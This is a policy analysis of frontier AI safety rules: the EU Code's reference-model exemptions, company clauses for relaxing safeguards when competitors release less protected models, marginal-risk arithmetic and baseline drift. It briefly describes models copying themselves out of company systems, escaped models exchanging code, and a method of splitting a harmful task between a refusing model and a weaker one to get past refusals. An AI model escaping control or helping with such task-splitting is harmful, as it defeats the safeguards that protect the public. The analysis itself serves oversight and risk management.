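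The literal wording of the rule on public summaries of Model Reports might let a developer claim that it need not publish anything because its model is similarly safe for one risk, even if the model is much more dangerous for another. The Code's general instruction is to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that basis, the model should have to qualify for every identified risk, as it must for the six-monthly updates.

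These reliefs mostly reduce outside scrutiny. The developer must still identify the new model's risks, put protections in place, report serious incidents and write a Model Report. The report must show how the reference model and the new model each meet the conditions that apply to them. The AI Office can therefore examine the developer's argument, even though independent evaluators don't have to repeat the tests behind it.

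It is less clear how much of its own testing the developer can skip. The Code's requirement to run state-of-the-art evaluations contains no exception for similarly safe models, but METR's example framework allows its imaginary company to conduct "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that the model remains within established bounds. METR cautions that its example may not fully adhere to the Code, but the Code does give some support for lighter testing. Appendix 2 mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, and one of the recitals lets developers avoid duplicating assessments that are still appropriate.

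The strict reading weakens the main argument for the arrangement. If a developer still has to run its own full evaluations, it mainly saves the effort of working with outsiders. That effort can be substantial. For example, a developer that wants to claim it couldn't find qualified evaluators must first have searched early, and the Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. But it would be odd to justify a rule by the effort of repeating tests if the rule removes the independent check on those tests and the developer still has to run them. On the more generous reading, the savings are real, and even more depends on the developer's account of the comparison.

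### One model, two risks

In an invented example, a company's older model, Alder, has completed the full process, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The company now builds Birch, a smaller and cheaper model that knows less science than Alder but has been trained to work on software for hours without supervision. Repeated runs of the same test vary by about two points, so the company chooses a safety margin of three. If Birch scores more than three points above Alder, the company treats the difference as more than negligible.

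To assess weapons risk, the company runs quick tests in three fields. Alder scores 64 on biology protocols, 58 on virology and 60 on chemistry, and Birch scores 55, 51 and 54. The smallest gap is six points, twice the safety margin. The company's analysis of nuclear and radiological weapons finds nothing new. Birch has the same filters as Alder and can't control laboratory equipment, and the company foresees no new way for someone to misuse it. Birch is therefore similarly safe or safer for this risk.

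For cyberattacks, Alder solves 41 percent of a set of hacking exercises and Birch solves 53 percent. The company can't reasonably call a 12-point increase minor. Birch's new ability to work for hours also creates a scenario that didn't exist for Alder, in which an attacker leaves many copies of Birch to search for weaknesses in widely used software. Birch therefore fails the comparison for cyberattacks, whatever its results in biology.

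The company can release Birch without an independent evaluation of its weapons-related abilities, but it has to look for outside experts to test its hacking. The same division applies to evaluators' access after release. If Birch is among the company's most capable models on the market, the company also has to update its report every six months, because failing the comparison for one risk is enough to lose the exemption from updates. Loss of control and manipulation each need a separate comparison. The hours of unsupervised work will probably be a problem in the loss-of-control comparison too, because they affect how long the model could act before anyone noticed.

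If Birch had scored 56 in virology, still below Alder's 58, the two-point gap would be smaller than the safety margin. The company couldn't tell whether Birch was really weaker or had just scored low by chance. It would have to repeat the test until it could justify a narrower margin, or explain why so small a possible gain couldn't materially raise the risk.

### When a reference model loses its status

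If several models rely on the same verdict, it can fail for all of them at once. Suppose researchers later find a reliable way around Alder's biological filters. The company then has reasonable grounds to believe Alder's risk is unacceptable, so Alder is no longer a safe reference model. The company must find another reference model for Birch within six months or complete all the work it had skipped for Birch by then.

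Six months is a long time for a dangerous model to stay on the market with reduced scrutiny, but the Code's other rules still apply during that time. Birch has the same filters as Alder, so the discovery is direct evidence about Birch too. If the company no longer judges Birch's risk acceptable, the Code requires it to act, for example by adding protections or restricting access. The allowance makes most sense when the problem is specific to the reference model. If Alder had lost its status because of an internet tool that Birch lacks, the company would need a new argument for Birch but would have little reason to think Birch had become dangerous.

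Appendix 2 doesn't directly address whether Birch, once it has its status for weapons, can serve as the reference for the company's next model. The stronger argument is that it can't. A model whose reference fails must complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which implies that such a model had not completed the full process before. A safe reference model released since July 2025 must have done so. In Birch's favour, one could argue that it has been through the same steps as any other model and has a Model Report, and that nothing in the definition excludes it.

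Under the stricter reading, Birch can still serve as a reference for some risks, because the status applies to each risk separately. Once outside experts have tested Birch's hacking and the company has found that risk acceptable, the company can reasonably compare the next model with Birch for cyberattacks. For weapons, it would have to go back to Alder or another model that went through the process without exemptions.

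It matters a great deal which reading is right. If every similarly safe model can become a reference, the result can be baseline drift, as with chains of approvals in medicine. The developer can dismiss each increase as minor, with no independent evaluation along the way. If each new model must be compared with Alder, the total increase will be hard to dismiss by the third or fourth model. A chain would also extend the deadlines. A model that relied on Birch might keep its status until Birch's six months ran out and then get another six months, so Alder's failure could take a year to affect it.

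The AI Office could remove the doubt with a sentence of guidance. The sensible rule would be that a model can serve as the reference for a risk only if it has no exemptions for that risk.

### From derived models to similar ones

The idea first applied to a narrower group of models. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) included "safe originator models" among the things developers should consider when analysing risk. In a sample framework from that period, METR described the counterpart, a "safely derived model", as one that a developer produces by making minor changes to a model it has already assessed. If the reasons for accepting the original clearly applied to the derived model, the developer could skip some or all of the derived model's assessment.

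Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, responded in *EU AI Act* by praising the draft for avoiding duplicated effort on derived models. Such models are very common because many companies adapt an existing model. Similarly, the chairs wanted companies that modify someone else's model to have duties limited to the extent of the modification.

The final Code dropped the requirement that a similarly safe model belong to the same family as the reference model. It can even come from a different company, as long as it passes the comparison. This is fairer to a developer that trains a weaker model from scratch, which would have had no relief under the earlier requirement. It also removes a loophole. A small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour considerably, so two models from the same family aren't necessarily equally safe.

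The older idea had the advantage that two models with mostly the same weights probably share many traits that nobody has tested. Independently trained models may get the same scores and still behave differently in situations the benchmarks don't cover. The final Code therefore relies more on benchmarks than the drafts did, and its requirements for visibility and a safety margin have to make up for the lack of shared ancestry. Developers could reasonably use a wider margin when the two models are unrelated.

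Outsiders can't easily see how developers use the rule. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. A signatory that relies on Appendix 2 explains this in its Model Report to the AI Office, and a successful claim can remove the need for a public summary. A missing summary wouldn't prove that a developer had made such a claim, because the Code requires publication only where it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

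The signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. It would be a suitable place to decide what "negligible" means and whether an exempted model can become a reference. Even a published yearly count of the models that have relied on Appendix 2, with the risks and reference models involved, would let outsiders see whether chains are forming, and it would reveal very little about any company's technology.

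### The frontier and downloadable models

Like Appendix 2, the EU's AI Act compares models, but it does so to decide which ones pose systemic risk. Article 3(64) counts a model's capabilities as high-impact if they equal or surpass those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a systemic risk must be specific to such capabilities. The compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The underlying test is how the model compares with the most advanced ones.

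The frontier moves as more capable models are released. A model that matched the frontier in the summer of 2025 counted as having high-impact capabilities then. An identical model released after the frontier has moved well past that level may not count as having them, although it can give a would-be attacker exactly the same help. Falling behind the frontier therefore shows only that more capable models exist. A safe reference model's abilities stay where they were when the developer accepted them, so comparing a new model with it can show that the new model is no more dangerous than something already judged acceptable.

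The drafting chairs wanted the narrow scope anyway. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, and they urged the European Commission to raise the compute threshold, make it easier for developers to contest the presumption, or state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Their concern about burdening companies whose models are unremarkable is reasonable. But if the best models are already dangerous, the ones just behind them may be too, and a definition that moves with the best models can exempt the ones behind before anyone has shown that they are safe.

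The Code exempts developers from its security measures for a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Those measures normally require developers to protect a model's weights against theft, by outsiders or by their own staff, and against the model copying itself out of the company's systems. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free.

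The test is much looser than the one in Appendix 2. The downloadable model may come from any company, and nobody needs to have found it safe. The Code requires no particular benchmarks, no safety margin and no separate comparison for each risk. It also doesn't specify whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse in every relevant field, which could matter a great deal for a model that is mediocre in general but unusually good at hacking. The purpose of the exemption supports the stricter interpretation, since a thief who wants a hacking tool would still have reason to steal that model if it hacks better than the downloadable one.

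Even on that interpretation, the argument works better for theft than for a model that escapes by itself. The danger from an escaped model depends partly on what it tends to do, but the exemption depends only on capabilities. A less capable model with worse tendencies could cause harm that the more capable downloadable one would not. The exemption also expands without any change to the Code, because whenever a company releases the weights of a more capable model for download, developers may stop applying the Code's security measures to every model inferior to it, including models that needed protection the day before.

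## Comparing with what other developers have released

The Code's reasoning about stolen weights can apply to almost any safeguard. For example, a model's refusal to answer a dangerous question may not protect anyone if another company's model will answer it.

This reasoning became prominent in AI policy through a dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Several studies had warned that such models could help with phishing, disinformation or dangerous biology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much the models added to what people could already do with closed models and existing tools such as search engines. They concluded that the research of the time couldn't answer this, and they proposed six steps for doing so:

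1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning harm beyond the existing level that those defences wouldn't stop.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Showing that an open model can write a convincing phishing email completes little more than the framework's first step, because criminals can write such emails themselves and mail services already filter many of them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues also judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools. But they found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, which would be hard to defend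 against.

The idea then spread from open models to the whole industry. Williams and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The purpose had changed by then. The 2024 framework was for judging whether the evidence justified worrying about a class of models, whereas a company with such a clause uses it to decide whether a competitor's conduct justifies relaxing its own safeguards. The baseline had also changed, from closed models in the work of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues to open models for some developers of closed ones. If each group uses the other as its baseline, both can report a small marginal risk while the total risk grows.

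### Why a safeguard can be worth little

Suppose that 100 people would use a company's model to prepare an attack if the company removed its filters. When the filters block them, a share *s* of these people get equally good help from another model. The filters then prevent:

attempts prevented = 100 × (1 − *s*)

If there is no other model, *s* is zero and the filters prevent all 100 attempts. If an equally capable model with weak safeguards is easy to find and use, *s* might be 0.95, and the filters would then prevent only five. The case for relaxing them is strongest when the other model's weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies.

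The filters' drawbacks don't shrink along with their benefit. The filters still block some biologists and security staff with legitimate questions, and those customers may move to the less careful competitor. Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring of training, testing and other uses of its strongest models added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run them. A company could reasonably argue that the money would save more lives if spent on vaccines or on fixing vulnerable software.

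This is a serious argument, and people can make it in good faith. But it depends almost entirely on *s*, which nobody has measured, and on the assumption that all the harm comes from people who choose between models.

### What the companies have written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most precise clause on other developers' releases. It allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area when another developer creates or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that they are. The framework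 defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High capability significantly increases existing routes to such harm, while Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk". The clause leaves that possibility open, but it changes only the safeguards, not the capability thresholds. OpenAI still measures its High biological threshold against the tools of 2021, so a competitor's release can't lower a model's High rating.

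OpenAI also considers competitors' models when its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. The group takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments" by reviewing other companies' models above the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework doesn't apply the four conditions to this review or explain how the review relates to the clause. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient without any public acknowledgement.

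Anthropic's policy has increasingly taken competitors into account. In 2023 it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, and it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

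The 2026 policy no longer treats this as an exception. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations alone. If it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, its Risk Report must compare competitors' models and protections with its own. The report must also explain how the comparison affected Anthropic's assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve it.

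The extra approval is a real safeguard because it takes the final decision away from the two executives who normally make it. However, Anthropic decides what counts as a "major" role, and the policy has no equivalent to OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor.

Anthropic also uses comparisons with competitors to raise its standards. It calls a model "highly capable" if the model crosses its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary.

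These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. So the filing doesn't automatically make any existing model "highly capable", but Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead also covers a model it will develop imminently.

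The two promises leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic and a careless competitor approach the threshold together. Neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and the competitor would lack strong safety measures. Yet the pressure to relax would be greatest in this situation. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its promises don't cover, but this is a statement of intent and leaves the decision open.

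Missing evidence also has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI can't use its clause to lower its safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor's are weak, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay don't take effect if it can't tell whether it is ahead or whether its competitors are careful. Since companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models, OpenAI's arrangement is safer in this respect.

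Meta's first framework, from February 2025, made the comparison part of its definition of danger. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario wouldn't occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this meant that a Meta model couldn't reach the threshold if an equally capable model was on the market. If two companies each released a model that could help cause the same catastrophe, neither model would uniquely enable it. Meta wouldn't have had to announce that it was relying on a competitor's model.

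In April 2026, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" as its main standard. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* generally requires only that a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which means being a material factor in the outcome. Two models can both be material factors, so a competitor's release no longer automatically keeps Meta's model below the threshold. The older standard still applies in one part of the Critical threshold, which covers deployments that could uniquely enable a scenario when Meta can't mitigate the risk. Meta also changed the measure for a critical-risk model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". More models can now reach the thresholds, but Meta can still proceed with them if the safeguards are good enough.

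The baseline in Meta's new framework isn't entirely consistent. Its cyberattack scenarios refer to the cost and time an attack would take without frontier AI, which excludes competitors' models from the baseline. But its definition of an uplift study lets the control group use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If the control group has a strong competing model, Meta's model may appear to add little, even if it could contribute substantially to an attack.

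The other three companies say less. Williams and colleagues quote their frameworks as they stood in October 2025:

- Google DeepMind could adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities weren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. It also considered some protections much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopted them. It had dropped an earlier, broader statement that its own adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.
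- Microsoft considered what a model added to currently available tools and information, including open-weight models.
- Amazon asked whether a model gave material help beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. It didn't specify whether those tools included other AI models.

It is unclear whether any company has lowered its safeguards on these grounds. OpenAI's clause on competitors was still in force in spring 2026, when OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Its most prominent decision since then was to strengthen safeguards, with stricter isolation and more monitoring, after it found preliminary evidence in August that its model Astra might have Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and called for stronger safeguards. In the August announcement,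 it also promised changes to the framework but did not mention the clause.

Anthropic has to analyse competitors only if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high. The conditions for relying on marginal risk don't seem to have existed this summer, at least for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. If a company's framework doesn't require an announcement, outsiders might never learn that a competitor's model had influenced a decision.

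### Three judgments that all have to be right

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to relax its safeguards without adding risk must correctly establish that another developer's model is capable enough to be dangerous, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. If the company had an independent 90 percent chance of being right about each, it would be right about all three only 73 percent of the time (0.9³). None of the frameworks Williams and colleagues studied explained how a company would establish these things.

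The dangerous mistake in judging a competitor's model is to overrate its capability. Competitors have commercial reasons to advertise their models' abilities. A developer can be unsure even about its own model, as Anthropic was about Claude Opus 4, and in that case Anthropic applied more protection because of the uncertainty. Under a competitor clause, an equally uncertain judgment about someone else's model could lead a developer to apply less protection.

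The company can also underrate the other model's safeguards. If a competitor's model answers a dangerous question in a test, the company may conclude that the competitor has no protection. But the competitor may have detected the question, flagged the account and stopped the user before they could do any harm. Companies often keep such measures confidential, and two companies can get equal protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards, and that competition could encourage them to overrate their own and underrate their competitors'.

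OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor has the same difficulty, because it requires the same comparison. It also sets no minimum margin. But sharing supporting information, as OpenAI promises to do, would give outsiders and the competitor a chance to object.

The last judgment is about everyone who might misuse either model, and it determines the share *s* in the earlier formula. For *s* to be close to one, would-be attackers must know that the other model can help them and be able to switch to it easily. But some may know only the most famous models, or lack the hardware or skill to run an open one. Suppose that, of the 100 people, 30 have never heard of the less protected model and another 20 can't get it to work. Then *s* is 0.5, and the filters prevent 50 attempts rather than five. The most famous companies therefore have the least reason to assume that people they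 turn away will find help elsewhere.

### When a second model adds risk

Many harms don't come from people looking for a dangerous model. Suppose a chatbot without good safeguards gives health advice that seriously injures one user per million each year, and good safeguards prevent 90 percent of these injuries. A careless company has 20 million users and no good safeguards, so 20 of its users are injured each year. A careful company has 30 million users and good safeguards, so three of its users are injured, which brings the total for both companies to 23.

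Now the careful company notices that an equally capable chatbot is already available with weaker safeguards, and weakens its own to match. Its chatbot then injures 30 people instead of three, and the total rises from 23 to 50. Each user faces no more danger than the competitor's users already did, but more people are exposed to it. The competitor's chatbot made no difference to the 27 additional people, because they weren't looking for bad advice and wouldn't have gone elsewhere to get it.

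The careful company might reply that its safeguards annoy people and drive them to the careless competitor. That would indeed reduce the benefit. If *x* million users leave because of the safeguards, the yearly total is:

(20 + *x*) + 0.1 × (30 − *x*) = 23 + 0.9*x*

If 10 million leave, the total is 32, well below 50. It reaches 50 only if all 30 million leave. So in this example, keeping the safeguards is better if anyone stays and no worse if everyone leaves. The result would change if the safeguards drew new people to AI products, or if losing customers made the careful company less able to improve safety elsewhere, but the company would need evidence of either effect.

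The company clauses concern catastrophes, so they mostly don't cover bad health advice to individuals. A defender of the clauses could fairly object that the example uses the wrong kind of harm to test them. The number of users probably matters less for catastrophic misuse than whether a few determined people can get help at all.

But the objection doesn't cover loss of control, which is one of the catastrophes the companies worry about. Williams and colleagues consider a model with a 1 percent chance of causing such an event. If a second, independent model has the same chance, the probability that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. The risk nearly doubles because a model that escapes its developer's control isn't a substitute for another that might. Several escaped models could also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. The argument from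 availability works only when a person can replace one model with another, so companies would have good reason to limit their clauses to misuse. OpenAI's clause, however, applies to whole capability areas, including two, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, where its framework describes dangers from the model itself as well as from its users.

Two models used together can also complete tasks that neither could complete alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes how someone can split a harmful task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The capable model does the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and the weaker one does the rest.

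Competing models with different strengths create a similar problem. An attack might have two stages, both of which must succeed. One company's model might succeed 60 percent of the time at the first stage and 5 percent at the second, while a competitor's model has the rates reversed.

| Models available without safeguards | First stage | Second stage | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor's model only | 5% | 60% | 3% |
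| Company's model only | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 36% |

The company tests the two models separately and finds them equally dangerous. If it then removes its safeguards because the competitor has none, an attacker's chance of success rises from 3 to 36 percent. These figures are invented, and real models may overlap much more, but testing each model separately can't show how much they overlap. Under its framework, Meta "may" explore how risks arise in combination with other models. Any company that relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor's model should have to examine these combined risks.

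Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones, but they don't usually use the worst competitor as the baseline. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. They find the nearest parallel in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. Those laboratories, however, are strictly regulated.

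Courts may also refuse to judge each company only by the risk it adds. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, because the other mines offered no protection either. Some courts would still hold each owner liable. An AI company that removes a safeguard because of a competitor would also find it harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

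### Who sets the pace

The companies' best reply, made by Anthropic, is that if one developer paused to build protections while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy, so the world might end up less safe. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

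This is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause, but a weaker one for relaxing the safeguards on a released product. A filter that blocks questions about weapons costs money and drives away some customers, but it needn't delay the next model. Anthropic's plans reflect this difference. The company promises to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do, while its more ambitious recommendations depend partly on what others do.

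Security and monitoring during development are harder to separate from the pace of progress. OpenAI reported that its stricter research environments had caused great cost and delay. In the summer of 2026 it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. But by 1 September it was describing the safeguards it would use when it released Astra. Evidently, a leading developer could slow down for some weeks and still release a frontier model.

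Anthropic has since gone further. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused general release of new advanced models so its safety measures could keep up. These cases show that leading companies can restrain themselves without waiting for their competitors. But OpenAI's pause was short, and Anthropic's is too recent to show whether less careful developers will take advantage of it. Neither pause shows what would happen if a careful company stopped for a year.

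The reply also assumes that the good a careful developer does by staying at the frontier outweighs the risk it adds. That may be true, but every developer has an interest in believing it about itself. If four companies all consider themselves the careful one, each can use the argument to justify continuing. Anthropic's required analysis of benefits helps because the company would have to defend the assumption in writing, and the board and the trust could reject it.

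A single company that abandons its safeguards can give every other company with a competitor clause a reason to lower theirs. The least careful developer then influences the standard of protection as well as the pace. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits this effect, since a company that keeps it never becomes the least protective. It could still end up only slightly better than the worst, and small concessions by several companies could add up.

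In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on the day of the pause, Anthropic's chief executive rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including their safeguards and their willingness to hold a model back. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis, which treats competitors' risks as "unavoidably posed". A single company may be unable to avoid those risks, but all the companies together could. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

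Anthropic accepts that the lasting solution is for third parties to oversee all frontier developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until then, a company that relaxes a safeguard because of a competitor could at least name the competitor's model, publish the evidence that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and restore its own when the competitor improves. OpenAI's clause covers some of these steps but doesn't provide for restoring safeguards, so they could stay reduced after the reason for reducing them is gone.

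## Keeping the comparison point fixed

A developer's last release, its last accepted model and its strongest competitor's model all change over time. If one of them is the baseline, the standard for the next model can weaken without anyone deciding to accept more risk. Another view is that the baseline should stay fixed at a stated earlier point, such as a world without modern AI or one with only the models of 2023.

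### Before AI or after it

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) divide baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that would help most in causing harm. The key feature of a pre-AI baseline is that new releases don't change it, though the name is slightly misleading for a 2023 cutoff because GPT-4 came out in March of that year.

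Suppose novices complete 60 percent of a dangerous procedure with a new model, 55 percent with the best model already on the market, and 20 percent with the tools of 2023. The new model adds 40 points over the 2023 tools (the pre-AI baseline) but only 5 over the existing model (the post-AI baseline). A developer that reports "no significant uplift" could be using either baseline, and Alaga and Chen found that company policies often don't make clear which one applies. They worry most about a gradual move to post-AI baselines, because every model can then look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable.

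Alaga and Chen recommend that developers name the kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Naming the baseline takes one sentence in a report, but preparing to reduce the total risk is much harder, because no company controls it and someone has to decide beforehand how much is too much. A developer that compares its new models only with recent ones wouldn't know when the total risk had become unacceptably high.

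*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours limits on the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. But it says it is unclear whether the baseline for measuring that increase should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own. It also warns against including systems that competitors are expected to build, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers were still using a mixture of baselines, some based on human performance.

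### What "otherwise" means in Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in its 2026 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it could enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the team would "otherwise" have needed. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. In a footnote, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

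Without the footnote, the threshold could have the same flaw as Meta's old "uniquely enable" standard. Once a competitor had released a model that could replace the specialist, no later Anthropic model would reach the threshold. The footnote fixes the baseline at 2023, so every equally capable model reaches the threshold.

However, the baseline is only loosely fixed. The footnote gives 2023 only as an example, and Anthropic could choose another year without rewriting the threshold. The fixed date also applies only to judging whether a model is dangerous. When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a dangerous model, it may still take competitors into account. But in its Risk Reports it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat, so a favourable comparison can't replace that analysis.

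Anthropic's wording also avoids a problem with historical baselines, which is that risk can change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment or better vaccines. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 in 2023 and is 6 in 1,000 now, but would be 2 in 1,000 now if AI had stopped improving in 2023. The risk has risen by 5 in 1,000, and newer AI accounts for 4 of those 5. A world with "access only to" the models of 2023 can be the same as today's in every other respect, so comparing the two isolates the effect of newer AI. However, nobody can observe that world, whereas there are some records of the real 2023.

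Anthropic made a different choice for automated AI research. One way to reach that threshold is for AI progress to double, compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI. In July 2026 it clarified that a constant or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose progress was 10 points a year and would have fallen to 4 by now, but AI has kept it at 10. Progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than it was before. Anthropic's choice makes sense because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The example also shows that naming a year doesn't fully specify a fixed baseline.

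### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer's model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability. A rule exempts each new model from closer examination if it scores no more than 5 points above the previous one. The next ten releases each gain 3 points:

total increase = number of releases × step = 10 × 3 = 30 points

Every release was within the allowance, yet the last one scores 70. The rule would even have permitted an increase of 50. This is called baseline drift, and it can happen without anyone being dishonest or making a mistake. Equal increases in score can also add different amounts of risk. The gain from 67 to 70 may give an attacker the one skill they were still missing.

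The Frontier Model Forum describes this happening across the whole industry and calls it "risk creep." If five companies take turns releasing models and each compares its model with the newest one on the market, two releases from each are enough to add the same 30 points. Each company's own steps total only 6 points. Williams and colleagues call this kind of slow erosion a "boiling frog" effect, which a fixed baseline would reveal.

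Drift is worse if the rule states its allowance as a percentage of the current risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises against relative figures because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. Percentage increases also compound. If each of ten releases is allowed to add 10 percent to the existing risk, the total can grow to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰), and the tenth increase can be more than twice as large as the first.

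A developer also can't reliably recover the total change from the first model to the last by adding up its old comparisons. Suppose each comparison uses fresh test runs and has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the sum of ten comparisons has a standard error of 2 × √10, or about 6.3 points. A direct comparison between the first model and the last would have a standard error of only 2 points.

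### Three remedies

A developer can limit drift by always comparing with the original model, by capping the total increase, or by comparing with the last model it fully assessed. Applied to the ten releases above, the rules give these results:

| A release escapes closer examination if it scores | Releases flagged |
|---|---|
| At most 5 points above the previous release | None |
| At most 5 points above the original model | 2 to 10 |
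| At most 5 points above the previous release and 15 above the original | 6 to 10 |
| At most 5 points above the last fully assessed model | 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 |

A fixed comparison point is the simplest option and the hardest to evade, since splitting one large update into several small ones doesn't change the result. But it flags every model from the second release onward, so it no longer helps a developer decide which models most need attention or expensive tests. It is better suited to keeping safeguards in place.

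The cap on cumulative change allows ordinary progress for a while, and the 5-point limit still catches a sudden jump. But someone has to choose the cap and decide what happens when a model reaches it. If the developer can reset the comparison point to the sixth release, the cap only delays the drift.

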